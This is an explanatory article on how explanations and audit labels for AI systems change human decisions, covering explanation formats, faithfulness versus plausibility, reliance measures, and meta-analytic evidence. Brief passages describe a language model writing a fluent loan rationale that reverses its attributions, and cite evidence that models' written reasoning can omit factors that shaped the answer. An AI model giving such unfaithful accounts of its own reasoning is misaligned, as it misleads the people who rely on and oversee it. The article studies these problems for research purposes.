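# How explanations and audits of AI systems change human decisions

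## What are people shown when an AI system is explained or audited?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence to advise people rather than replace them. A model predicts whether a borrower will default or whether a scan contains a tumour, and a person then makes the decision. Researchers call this human-AI decision making, and they call the model's prediction or recommendation the AI advice. These models are often too complicated for anyone to read directly, so designers add information to the screen, such as an explanation of why the model gave this output, a report of how often it errs, or a label certifying that somebody has audited it. Researchers in explainable AI, or XAI, develop the explanations, and auditors produce the reports and labels.

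### One applicant, four displays

Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application that Pratama and Tseng (2026) examine in detail in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. The applicant is 34, rents a home, earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. Pratama and Tseng's credit-scoring model, trained on data from a set of 32,581 consumer loans, put the probability of default at 94%.

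The simplest display shows the officer only the 94% figure. This is AI-only support, the baseline that experimenters usually compare explanations against. She can compare the figure with her own reading of the file, but if the two disagree, she has no way to find out why.

A second display adds an explanation beside the score. It shows her that the size of the loan contributed +0.33 towards high risk, roughly three times as much as the next factor, while the venture purpose (−0.07) and the income (−0.06) lowered the risk. She can now check whether these reasons make sense. A loan as large as a year's income is a sensible reason for alarm. It is odder that a business venture counts in the applicant's favour, and she may want to look again.

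The third display replaces the explanation with a report of the model's errors by group. Suppose (these figures are made up) that the model wrongly flagged 20% of the applicants under 35 who went on to repay, and 10% of the older ones. Suppose also that 22% of applicants in each group default, about the rate in Pratama and Tseng's data, and that the model catches 80% of them. Then out of 1,000 younger applicants, the model flags 176 who will default and 156 who would have repaid, so nearly half of its warnings are false. Out of 1,000 older applicants, it flags 176 who will default and 78 who would have repaid, so about three in ten warnings are false. The officer now has reason to be slower to act on a warning about a 34-year-old, but she still can't tell whether this warning is false. The error rate may not describe her case very well either, because it combines a 94% score with scores barely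 above the threshold.

In the fourth display, a badge next to the score reads "independently audited". *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for such schemes, describes certification as independent verification against standards. A badge has no room to say what the standard required or by how much the model met it. Pratama and Tseng's checks of their own model show what can be left out. The model passed a test for unequal error rates between groups, with a gap of 0.064 against a limit of 0.10. But the test compared groups such as high earners and people with little debt, because the data didn't record race or gender. The model also failed their test of whether its probabilities match the actual rate of default. A badge based on the first test would be accurate but would leave out all of these details. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) points out that a label can also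 signal the provider's intention to be transparent.

### One output or many

The second display differs from the third and fourth in what it is about. An explanation, as the word is used here, concerns one output. An audit result concerns how a model behaves over many cases: its accuracy, its errors on a subgroup, its bias. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, draw the same line in their survey of over 100 papers, sorting what people see into predictions, information about a prediction and information about the model. (Some information about the model is explanatory too, such as a chart of which inputs matter most overall. XAI researchers call that a global explanation and the one-case kind a local one.)

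Different people need different kinds of explanation. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, imagine a bank where a loan officer wants to know whether the model's recommendation for one applicant is justified. Another applicant, whom the bank turned down, wants to know why and what he could change. A bank executive wants assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable in general.

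Auditors can reach their findings without seeing inside the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes a black-box audit as one in which the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The auditor might, for example, change an applicant's recorded race and check whether the recommendation changes. The same test explains a single output when run on one applicant and produces an audit result when run on ten thousand.

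An explanation helps people decide whether to accept a particular recommendation, while an audit result helps them decide whether to use the model at all, for whom, and how literally to take its numbers. People can go wrong when they use one in place of the other. Ten sensible explanations do not establish that a model treats groups equally, and a model with 90% accuracy may still be wrong about a particular applicant. But an officer who notices in one explanation that the applicant's sex changed the score has good reason to ask for an audit, though she would need many more cases to know how much sex affects the model's scores.

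### The forms an explanation can take

Four forms recur in the experiments, and they give the reader quite different information. Even so, the choice among them seems to affect people's accuracy less than one might expect, according to *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026).

*Feature attribution* assigns each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as "credit amount +0.13, age −0.12". The best-known method, SHAP, adds the applicant's details one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each detail changes the prediction. The officer's second display was a feature attribution.

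A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have to change for the system to give a different output: "with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan". *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), from which this example is adapted, proposed the form for people subject to automated decisions. The aim was to give a rejected applicant something they could understand, contest or act on without learning how the model works inside, so an ideal counterfactual describes the smallest change that would alter the output. A loan officer can also use it to see how close the applicant was to approval. Its weakness is that several counterfactuals can be true at once. A shorter loan might also have changed the decision, but an applicant told only about income will not know that.

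*Similar examples* are past cases that resemble the present one: "these three earlier applicants were much like Alice, and all of them repaid". Lai and colleagues stress that the display should include the actual outcomes of those cases. The outcomes give the officer some evidence about borrowers as well as about the model.

A *narrative explanation* is a rationale written in ordinary language, such as "the amount requested counts against the applicant, but her age and the purpose of the loan outweigh it". These days, a language model usually writes it from the attributions. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) argue that such a text should connect its facts into a story of causes and effects, because people understand stories better than lists. Their example says of the model, "It starts by looking at the requested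 credit amount". The applicant's age then pulls the assessment back, and other factors build on that shift. This is easy to follow, but the attributions are five numbers with no order of events, so the writer added the sequence.

### Explanations that sound right and are not

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what produced the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two because an explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case.

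In the lending example of the 94% applicant, Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the main attributions, each marked as raising or lowering the risk, and asked for two or three sentences. The resulting text listed the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans as raising the risk, but according to the attributions, age, income and venture plans had all lowered it. The text also omitted the size of the loan, by far the largest factor. Pratama and Tseng remark that the text "would pass casual review". They think the language model relied on common beliefs about credit, such as that young borrowers and new ventures are risky. A loan officer probably holds the same beliefs, which makes this error hard for her to notice. This is one case with one small model, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

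Better systems can describe the attributions accurately. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for another rejected loan, which attributes the rejection to a repayment period of 48 months, when approved applicants averaged about 18. The narrative matches the attributions it drew on in value, direction and rank. But the accurate and inaccurate narratives read equally smoothly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need one. A program can at least check the text against the attributions, and Pratama and Tseng recommend doing so before anyone sees the text.

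Even then, the attributions are approximations. On Pratama and Tseng's model, the input that ranked first under LIME, another popular attribution method, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that perfect faithfulness is unattainable and that explanations should be judged by whether they are faithful enough for their purpose. This is harder to judge when the adviser is a language model that writes out its own reasoning. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that such reasoning can read like a logical derivation while omitting factors that affected the answer. Researchers can test for this only indirectly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

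### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's stated belief that the AI is dependable, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice in the final decision. In a typical loan experiment, such as the one in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), reliance is the share of applications on which participants do what the AI recommended.

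Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may distrust an AI system and still have to rely on it. For example, an officer who must write a justification each time she departs from a model's score will often follow the score even when she distrusts the model.

Neither trust nor reliance settles whether the decision was any good. For that one has to know whether the advice was right, which gives four possibilities. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, lay them out much like this:

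| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | appropriate reliance | overreliance |
| The person rejects it | underreliance | appropriate reliance |

An officer who follows every recommendation never underrelies on the model, and if the model is accurate, her record will look excellent. Raees and Papangelis would not call this appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying. Her results depend entirely on the model, so she will repeat all of its mistakes.

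### Two hopes that can conflict

People who add explanations and audit results to AI advice hope that users will accept the system more readily and that they will get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Both goals can be described as "improving trust", so they are easy to confuse.

An explanation can make people rely more on an AI system while making their decisions worse, as an invented example shows. A model recommends approving or rejecting each of 100 applications, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Without an explanation, the officer follows 70 of the right recommendations and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. She makes 80 correct decisions, because she also overrules 10 of the model's mistakes. If an explanation makes every recommendation more convincing, she might follow 76 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. She then follows the model in 94 cases instead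 of 80, and may well report more trust in it, but makes only 78 correct decisions. If the explanation instead helps her see which recommendations are bad, she might follow 72 of the right ones and only 4 of the wrong ones. She then follows the model in 76 cases and makes 88 correct decisions.

The hopes do not always conflict. If the officer had been rejecting good advice out of general suspicion, anything that made her more accepting would have helped. Whether she benefits depends on the advice she newly accepts. In the first variant, she newly accepted 6 right recommendations and 8 wrong ones, so she did worse overall.

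A plausible explanation serves the first hope whether or not the model is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as convincingness "regardless of whether the model was correct". The second hope depends on explanations looking worse when the advice is worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the usual reasoning that a person who sees a faulty explanation will examine the prediction more carefully. They also describe a rival account in which the mere presence of an explanation raises trust, so faulty explanations would reassure people too.

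An explanation can improve people's decisions even if it is not faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. The highlights contain no information about how the model works, but users would still make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the model's answer.

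An audit label is less useful than any of these for separating good scores from bad. It cannot help the officer do so, because the same label appears beside every score the model produces. It may help the bank decide whether to buy the model. If it affects the officer's decisions at all, it can only make her more or less willing to follow all of the model's advice.

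## How is a change in human decisions measured?

An explanation has changed a decision if the person would have decided differently without it. Researchers can't observe this directly, because a loan officer who has judged an application with an explanation can't judge it afresh without one. Instead, they compare groups of people who saw different displays, or ask each person for an answer before the advice appears and again afterwards.

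### Three groups of participants

In the standard experiment, researchers randomly assign people to three groups. One group decides without AI, another gets advice from an AI, and the third gets the same advice with an explanation. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a difference in their results that is too large to be luck comes from what they saw.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that officers decide 70% of applications correctly when unaided, 78% with the AI's advice alone, and 79% with the advice and an explanation. The advice produced eight of the nine percentage points of improvement, and the explanation produced one. Researchers who left out the advice-only group would credit the explanation with all nine.

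The unaided group shows whether the AI improved decisions. It also allows a stricter test, complementary performance, which is met when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. If the model in this example is right 80% of the time by itself, the officers fail that test with or without explanations.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyse an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which several groups of participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw a heatmap over the text, and one group saw the verdict with a random heatmap. People with random heatmaps were more accurate and accepted the AI's answer more often than those with the verdict alone, but they scored lower on both measures than those with real heatmaps. The random heatmap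 works like a placebo, giving an idea of how much of an effect comes merely from seeing something that looks like an explanation.

Some researchers instead show every participant all the versions in random order. They need fewer participants because each person's decisions are compared with her own, but what she learns from one version may affect her decisions in the next.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

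With random assignment, researchers can measure an average effect, but not whether a particular officer who ended up agreeing with the model changed her mind or had thought the same all along. For that, they use a two-step design in which the participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and may then revise. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design. Four showed the case and the advice together, so some studies used both designs.

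The two-step design yields more information, but it may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People who answer before seeing the advice have already studied the case and may be reluctant to change their answer. In many workplaces, people see the score from the start. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues ran both versions of an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy. This doesn't settle whether answering first affected how people used the advice, because they can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

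When people see the task, the AI's advice and any explanation all at once, researchers can count how often people agree with the AI and how often their decisions are correct, but cannot observe whether anyone changed their mind.

### The measures of reliance

An extended version of the invented example shows how the common measures work. An officer decides 100 applications, and the model is right on 80 of them. Her first answers are right on 70 applications, including 56 of the 80 where the model is right and 14 of the 20 where it is wrong. She can only approve or reject, so she and the model disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 38 applications, of which the model is right on 24 and she is right on 14.

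She then sees the model's advice without explanations and changes some of those 38 answers. She corrects 12 of her 24 mistakes and keeps 10 of her 14 right answers. A second officer starts with the same first answers but sees the advice with explanations. He corrects 16 of the mistakes and keeps only 7 of the right answers.

| Measure | Formula | AI-only support | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
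| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 78/100 = 78% | 85/100 = 85% |
| Switch fraction | switches to the advice ÷ first answers that differed from it | 16/38 = 42% | 23/38 = 61% |
| Relative AI reliance | wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers that met right advice | 12/24 = 50% | 16/24 = 67% |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ right first answers that met wrong advice | 10/14 = 71% | 7/14 = 50% |
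| Accuracy after initial disagreement | right final decisions ÷ first answers that differed from the advice | 22/38 = 58% | 23/38 = 61% |
| Accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all decisions | 78/100 = 78% | 79/100 = 79% |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to collect but the hardest to interpret. On 62 of the 100 applications, the officers had reached the model's answer before they saw it, so most of their agreement is coincidence. The switch fraction excludes this coincidental agreement, but studies define it differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) counts switches as a share of initial disagreements, as the table does, while Raees and Papangelis describe the measure as a share of all decisions.

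Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance take into account whether the advice was right, unlike the agreement rate and the switch fraction. Researchers need both because an officer who always switched would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, while one who never switched would score the reverse. In the example, the explanations raised one score and lowered the other.

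"Overreliance" has two meanings in these studies. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the word only for people who give up a correct first answer to follow wrong advice. By that definition, the officer with AI-only support overrelied in 4 cases out of 14, or 29%. The broader definition, given earlier, also includes the 6 applications that she and the model both got wrong from the start, which makes 10 cases out of 20. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* leaves out such cases because nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. That is fair, but the advice may have stopped her from reconsidering. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the broader definition and ten the narrower, so overreliance figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same definition.

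For numerical answers, researchers use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If the officer first puts an applicant's probability of default at 40%, the model estimates 94%, and she settles on 67%, the weight is (67 − 40) / (94 − 40) = 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the model's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when her first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it is erratic when the two are close. Like the switch fraction, it doesn't measure whether she was right to move.

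### Why the AI's own accuracy matters

In the example, the explanations raised agreement by seven points and accuracy by only one. To see why, let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *C* be the person's accuracy in those cases and *W* her accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. Every case belongs to one group or the other, so her overall accuracy is the average of *C* and *W*, weighted by how often each situation arises:

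accuracy = pC + (1 − p)W

When a decision has only two options, anyone who is wrong when the AI is wrong has agreed with it. The agreement rate is therefore *pC* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *W*), where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *C* is the share of those cases that people also get right, and *W* is the share that people get right among the cases the AI gets wrong. If *W* falls while *p* and *C* stay the same, people agree with the AI more often but are right less often.

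The officers' figures fit this formula. Explanations raised *C* from 0.85 (68 of 80) to 0.90 (72 of 80) and lowered *W* from 0.50 (10 of 20) to 0.35 (7 of 20). With the model right 80% of the time, accuracy goes from

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78

to

0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.79.

Now give the same explanations to the same officers, who react in the same way, but with a model that is right only 70% of the time. Accuracy goes from

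0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.745

to

0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.735.

The explanation raises accuracy by one point in the first case and lowers it by one point in the second. In general, its effect is 0.05*p* − 0.15(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of advice that is right. People lost three times as much accuracy on wrong advice as they gained on right advice, so the explanation improves overall accuracy only if right advice is more than three times as common as wrong advice, which means *p* must be above 0.75.

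Experimenters often choose *p* themselves by selecting which cases to show. A result such as "explanations improved accuracy by one point" may therefore reflect that choice as much as the explanations, which also matters when analysts pool effect sizes from many studies. Reporting *C* and *W* separately solves most of the problem, since a bank can then substitute its own model's accuracy for *p*. The bank can't assume that *C* and *W* will stay the same when *p* changes, though, because people who see more errors may become more careful.

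In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice into parts. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference well within chance. The paper cautions against concluding from the overall gain that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, following all of it slightly more often is enough to raise appropriate reliance overall.

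### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

The officer with explanations made 21 mistakes, but he would have made 20 by following the model every time. Overreliance looks like his main problem if we only compare the 13 mistakes in which he followed wrong advice with the 8 in which he rejected right advice.

Guo and colleagues find the same contradiction in published research. People with AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow the advice more, but a count of their errors suggests that they should follow it less. Guo and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by its outcome. People don't know the outcome when they decide, so the best they can do is work out whether they or the AI is more likely to be right.

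Their alternative treats the person's first answer and the AI's advice as two recommendations, and her final decision as a choice between them. The *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which she chooses the AI's advice. In the example, this is the switch fraction, which is 16 of 38 with AI-only support and 23 of 38 with explanations.

The next step is to calculate what an ideal decision-maker would score. The *rational baseline* is the score from always using the better of the two sources. Here, that means following the model every time and getting 80 right. The *rational benchmark* is the score from choosing case by case, knowing exactly how often each source is right in that kind of case.

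Suppose the file shows whether each applicant is salaried or self-employed. Of the 38 disagreements, 24 involve salaried applicants, and the model is right in 21 of these. The other 14 involve self-employed applicants, and the officer is right in 11. An ideal decision-maker would follow the model on the salaried applicants and the officer on the self-employed ones, and would get 32 of the 38 right. Adding the 56 applications that both sources got right brings the total to 88. The model alone gets 80 right, so combining the two sources can add at most 8 correct decisions.

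Guo and colleagues then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the model as often as the real officer did, which was 16 times with AI-only support. She would use all 16 on salaried applicants, where she could expect the model to be right 14 times. The officer's own answer would be right once on the 8 remaining salaried applicants and 11 times on the self-employed. The total is 14 + 1 + 11 + 56 = 82.

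This intermediate score splits the officer's shortfall in two. She got 78 right, 10 fewer than the benchmark of 88. She lost six of those points (88 to 82) by following the model too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. She lost the other four (82 to 78) by following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. They divide each loss by the 8 points that combining the sources could add, which gives 0.75 and 0.5. The sum exceeds 1 because she did worse than the baseline.

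The officer with explanations follows the model in 23 disagreements, close to the ideal 24, so his reliance loss is less than one point. But he scores only 79, and his discrimination loss is more than eight points, twice that of his colleague. The explanations led him to follow the model about as often as he should, but in the wrong cases. Someone who measured only accuracy would see just a one-point improvement.

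The distinction between how often people follow an AI and which of its answers they accept changed the interpretation of a well-known experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues. People answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations raised their accuracy when the AI was right, lowered it when the AI was wrong, and made no clear difference overall. Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people in every group followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so making people more sceptical in general would probably have helped little.

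In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting the human answers, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementary performance, whatever display it used. People who saw the AI's accuracy figure had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw heatmaps, even though the figure was the same for every review. A person who knows roughly how good the AI is can still combine that knowledge with her own confidence, which varies from one review to the next.

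This analysis also shows that the two designs in the re-arrest experiment produced different behaviour, despite similar accuracy. People who gave a first answer before seeing the advice had a lower reliance loss than people who saw everything at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The benchmark is the weakest part of the method. When every case is a unique text, researchers can't observe how often each source is right on cases just like it. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assume the ideal decision-maker could foresee the outcomes in the data. This makes the benchmark too high, though they report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions. The method also reduces the final decision to a choice between two answers, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often choose a value between the two. A discrimination loss may also arise because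 a person misjudges either the AI or herself.

Explanations do not raise the benchmark. The ideal decision-maker already sees the case and the advice and knows how reliable each is, so an explanation derived from them gives her no new information. If explanations help real people, they do so by making that information easier to use.

### What the person would have done otherwise

Statisticians who study medicines compare the outcome a patient would have with a drug to the outcome the same patient would have without it. They call these *potential outcomes*, and only one of them happens. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, apply the idea to decisions. For each job applicant, a manager has three potential decisions: what she would decide if the algorithm recommended hiring, if it recommended rejection, and if it made no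 recommendation.

McLaughlin and Spiess sort the eight possible combinations into four types of response. A manager *ignores* the algorithm if she would decide the same way in all three situations. She *complies* if she would do whatever it recommended, and *defies* it if she would do the opposite. She *changes* if a recommendation, whichever it was, would reverse the decision she would have made without one. They then assume that a recommendation can only push people towards what it recommends, which rules out defying and changing. The remaining questions are whether the manager complies on this applicant and, if not, what she would decide by herself.

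The agreement rate counts every decision that matches the advice, whether or not the advice changed it. A manager who hires after a recommendation to hire may have complied, or she may have ignored the advice and hired because she already wanted to. An explanation affects decisions by changing which applicants she complies on. It might also break the assumption that a recommendation to hire never makes her less willing to hire. If the model recommends someone and gives an absurd reason, she may become less willing to hire that person than if she had seen no advice at all.

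The approach also makes clear that people's response to a recommendation depends on the whole algorithm. A recommendation to hire means little if the algorithm recommends hiring everyone. So an experimenter who tests one model can't assume that people would react the same way to the same recommendation from another model.

McLaughlin and Spiess split the result of giving advice into two parts. The first is how good decisions would be if everyone followed the recommendations exactly and decided unaided where there were none. The second is how much people improve or worsen those decisions by departing from the recommendations. The most accurate model leads to the best decisions when everyone follows it, but a less accurate one can lead to better decisions if people know when to overrule it.

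An experiment with 1,083 people in an online hiring game demonstrated this. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithms used the applicant's personality type. An ideal decision-maker with only one of these pieces of information would get 76% of decisions right. All applicants for engineering jobs were good, and the participants knew it. One algorithm gave the recommendations that would be most accurate on their own. Another was designed on the assumption that people would judge engineering applicants correctly without help, so it ignored those applicants and gave the best recommendations for everyone else.

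| Group | Right decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate algorithm | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Algorithm that disregarded engineers | 81.6% | 25.6% |

In McLaughlin and Spiess's experiment, participants made better decisions with the algorithm whose advice they departed from more often, so a researcher who treated agreement as success would have picked the wrong algorithm. The experiment was an artificial game in which everyone knew exactly how roles and personality types combined, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real hiring. The results were stronger among participants who correctly answered questions about their algorithm, but they answered these questions after being assigned the algorithm, so those who passed in each group may not be comparable.

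### Why questionnaires are not enough

Asking people whether they trust the AI is much easier than measuring how it changes their decisions, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some measure of what participants thought or felt. Their answers are somewhat related to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they would rely on the system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was 0.425, which leaves about 82% of the variation in their behaviour unexplained.

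Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, measured both trust and behaviour. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine proposed changes to real software, each accompanied by a recommendation from GPT-4o. Every participant used three formats, for three changes each. One format showed only the recommendation, another added a list of review comments giving reasons, and the third also highlighted the relevant pieces of code and explained how each led to the comments. After each format, participants rated their trust on seven items such as "I am confident in the system".

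| Format | Trust (out of 5) | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| With review comments | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| With comments and detailed explanations | 3.99 | 77.5% |

People reported the most trust in the fullest format but followed the AI most often with the middle one. A company would therefore choose a different format depending on whether it used questionnaires or looked at people's decisions.

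The evidence for this reversal is only suggestive. After correction for multiple comparisons, the fullest format differed significantly from the barest in trust, and the middle format differed significantly from the barest in agreement. The middle and fullest formats did not differ significantly on either measure. Gao and colleagues also found a fault in the program that shuffled the tasks. It paired some code changes with certain formats more often than others, so some of the differences may be due to the code changes rather than the formats.

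Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations gave people more to question. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought the recommendation contradicted it, and went against the recommendation. The AI's recommendation matched the project's actual decision on all nine changes, so by the study's standard every disagreement was a mistake, even if it came from healthy scrutiny. In the accounting formula, *p* was 1, so the study measured *C* but could not measure *W*. It therefore can't show whether the same scrutiny would have caught bad advice.

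Self-reports are more useful when researchers can check them against behaviour. *Knowing About Knowing* tests whether people overrate themselves by subtracting the number of answers they got right from the number they think they got right.

### Does a long series of trials create overreliance?

Experiments need many decisions per person to estimate these rates, and participants may get tired or bored. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues list well-known studies that gave each participant 20 to 50 tasks and found overreliance. They suspected that people think about the advice at first but click through the later tasks without considering it.

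In one study, 47 people read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from five options. For each biography, they saw a prediction from a model that was right 80% of the time. The tasks came in ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block, which made it possible to track overreliance as the series went on. Some participants did all the blocks in one sitting, and others did one block at a time with at least an hour between blocks. The study also varied whether participants saw explanations, which were highlighted words.

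In the single sitting, people accepted about 47% of the wrong predictions in the first block and about 60% in the last, as estimated from the fitted trend. The time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. These changes could mean that people stopped making an effort, or that they came to trust a model that was usually right. Such trust would also develop outside the laboratory.

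The separate sessions should have distinguished the two accounts, since breaks ought to reduce fatigue, but they left the cause unresolved. Overreliance was no lower with breaks, and by one analysis it was higher. With breaks, it rose over the series for people who saw explanations and fell slightly for those who did not, though Zhang and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few participants. Some participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have replaced one annoyance with another.

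If overreliance grows at the same rate in every group, the comparison between explained and unexplained advice can still be valid, even though the level of overreliance in each group is inflated. But if people pay attention to explanations at first and later stop noticing them, the average over 50 trials describes neither phase. Reporting results by each trial's position in the series, as Zhang and colleagues do, would reveal this change without requiring more data.

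How much it matters depends on the job. A manager who hires twice a year resembles a participant in the first block, and a radiologist who reads dozens of scans in a shift may resemble one in the last. Participants are usually not professionals like these. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies recruited novices, who had less at stake and less knowledge to help them catch a wrong answer.

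## Do explanations improve decisions on average?

On average, people decide slightly more accurately with an AI's advice and an explanation than with the advice alone. They make roughly one more correct decision in a hundred, and this difference shrinks when researchers leave out the weakest experiments. People do much better with explained advice than with no help, but nearly all of that gain seems to come from the advice.

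These conclusions rest on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments into one estimate.

### The largest pooled estimate

Haag combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose between fixed answers to a question, such as whether a borrower will repay. For each comparison between two groups, Haag calculated the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference in their average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores. Haag averaged the SMDs, giving more weight to more precise ones. Haag assumed that the true effect varies between experiments, so the result estimates the average effect.

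One analysis, with 4,589 participants, compared explained AI advice with no support. The pooled standardized mean difference (SMD) was 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). The other, with 7,706 participants, compared explained advice with AI advice alone, and the SMD was 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). Because the two analyses draw on partly different experiments, subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the exact effect of the advice. But the gap is wide enough to support Haag's conclusion that most of the improvement comes from the AI's predictions.

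### What an SMD of 0.09 means

If participants' accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an SMD of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points, so a loan officer who would have got 78 of 100 applications right gets about 79 right. The interval runs from 0.1 to 1.6 points. A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier pooled a smaller set of experiments, and in those that compared explained with unexplained advice, the standard deviations ranged from about 5 to 12 points.

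Suppose we pick one person at random from each group. If explanations did nothing, the person who had them would score higher half the time. If scores follow a bell curve, that person would score higher about 52.5% of the time with an SMD of 0.09, and about 64% of the time with an SMD of 0.52.

An effect this small is very hard to detect in a single experiment. Researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it, but the 68 comparisons in Haag's analysis averaged about 113 participants each. Unsurprisingly, individual studies disagree about whether explanations help.

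A small effect may still be worth having. A bank that decides 100,000 applications a year would get 900 more of them right if the 0.9-point gain held for its own staff and model. Converting an SMD to percentage points requires care, though, because an SMD depends on how many decisions each participant made. Someone who is right 70% of the time can easily score 50% or 90% on ten decisions by luck, but over fifty decisions the score will usually stay much closer to 70%. Luck spreads out the scores more when each person makes fewer decisions, which makes the standard deviation larger and the SMD smaller. If scores varied only by luck, a one-point gain would be an SMD of 0.07 with ten decisions per person and 0.15 with fifty.

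### How well the estimate holds up

When Haag left out one study at a time, the SMD stayed between 0.08 and 0.10, so the result did not depend on any single study. A standard test also showed no sign of publication bias, which arises when disappointing results go unpublished.

The quality of the studies mattered more. Haag rated each study's risk of bias with a checklist from medical research. Studies did worse if, for example, they dropped more than a tenth of the participants from the analysis or didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. Of the 33 studies in the 27 articles, 17 had a low risk of bias, 12 raised some concerns and 4 had a high risk. The SMD for explained advice compared with AI-only support was 0.05 in the low-risk studies, which is not statistically significant. It was 0.11 in the studies with some concerns and 0.28 in the high-risk ones.

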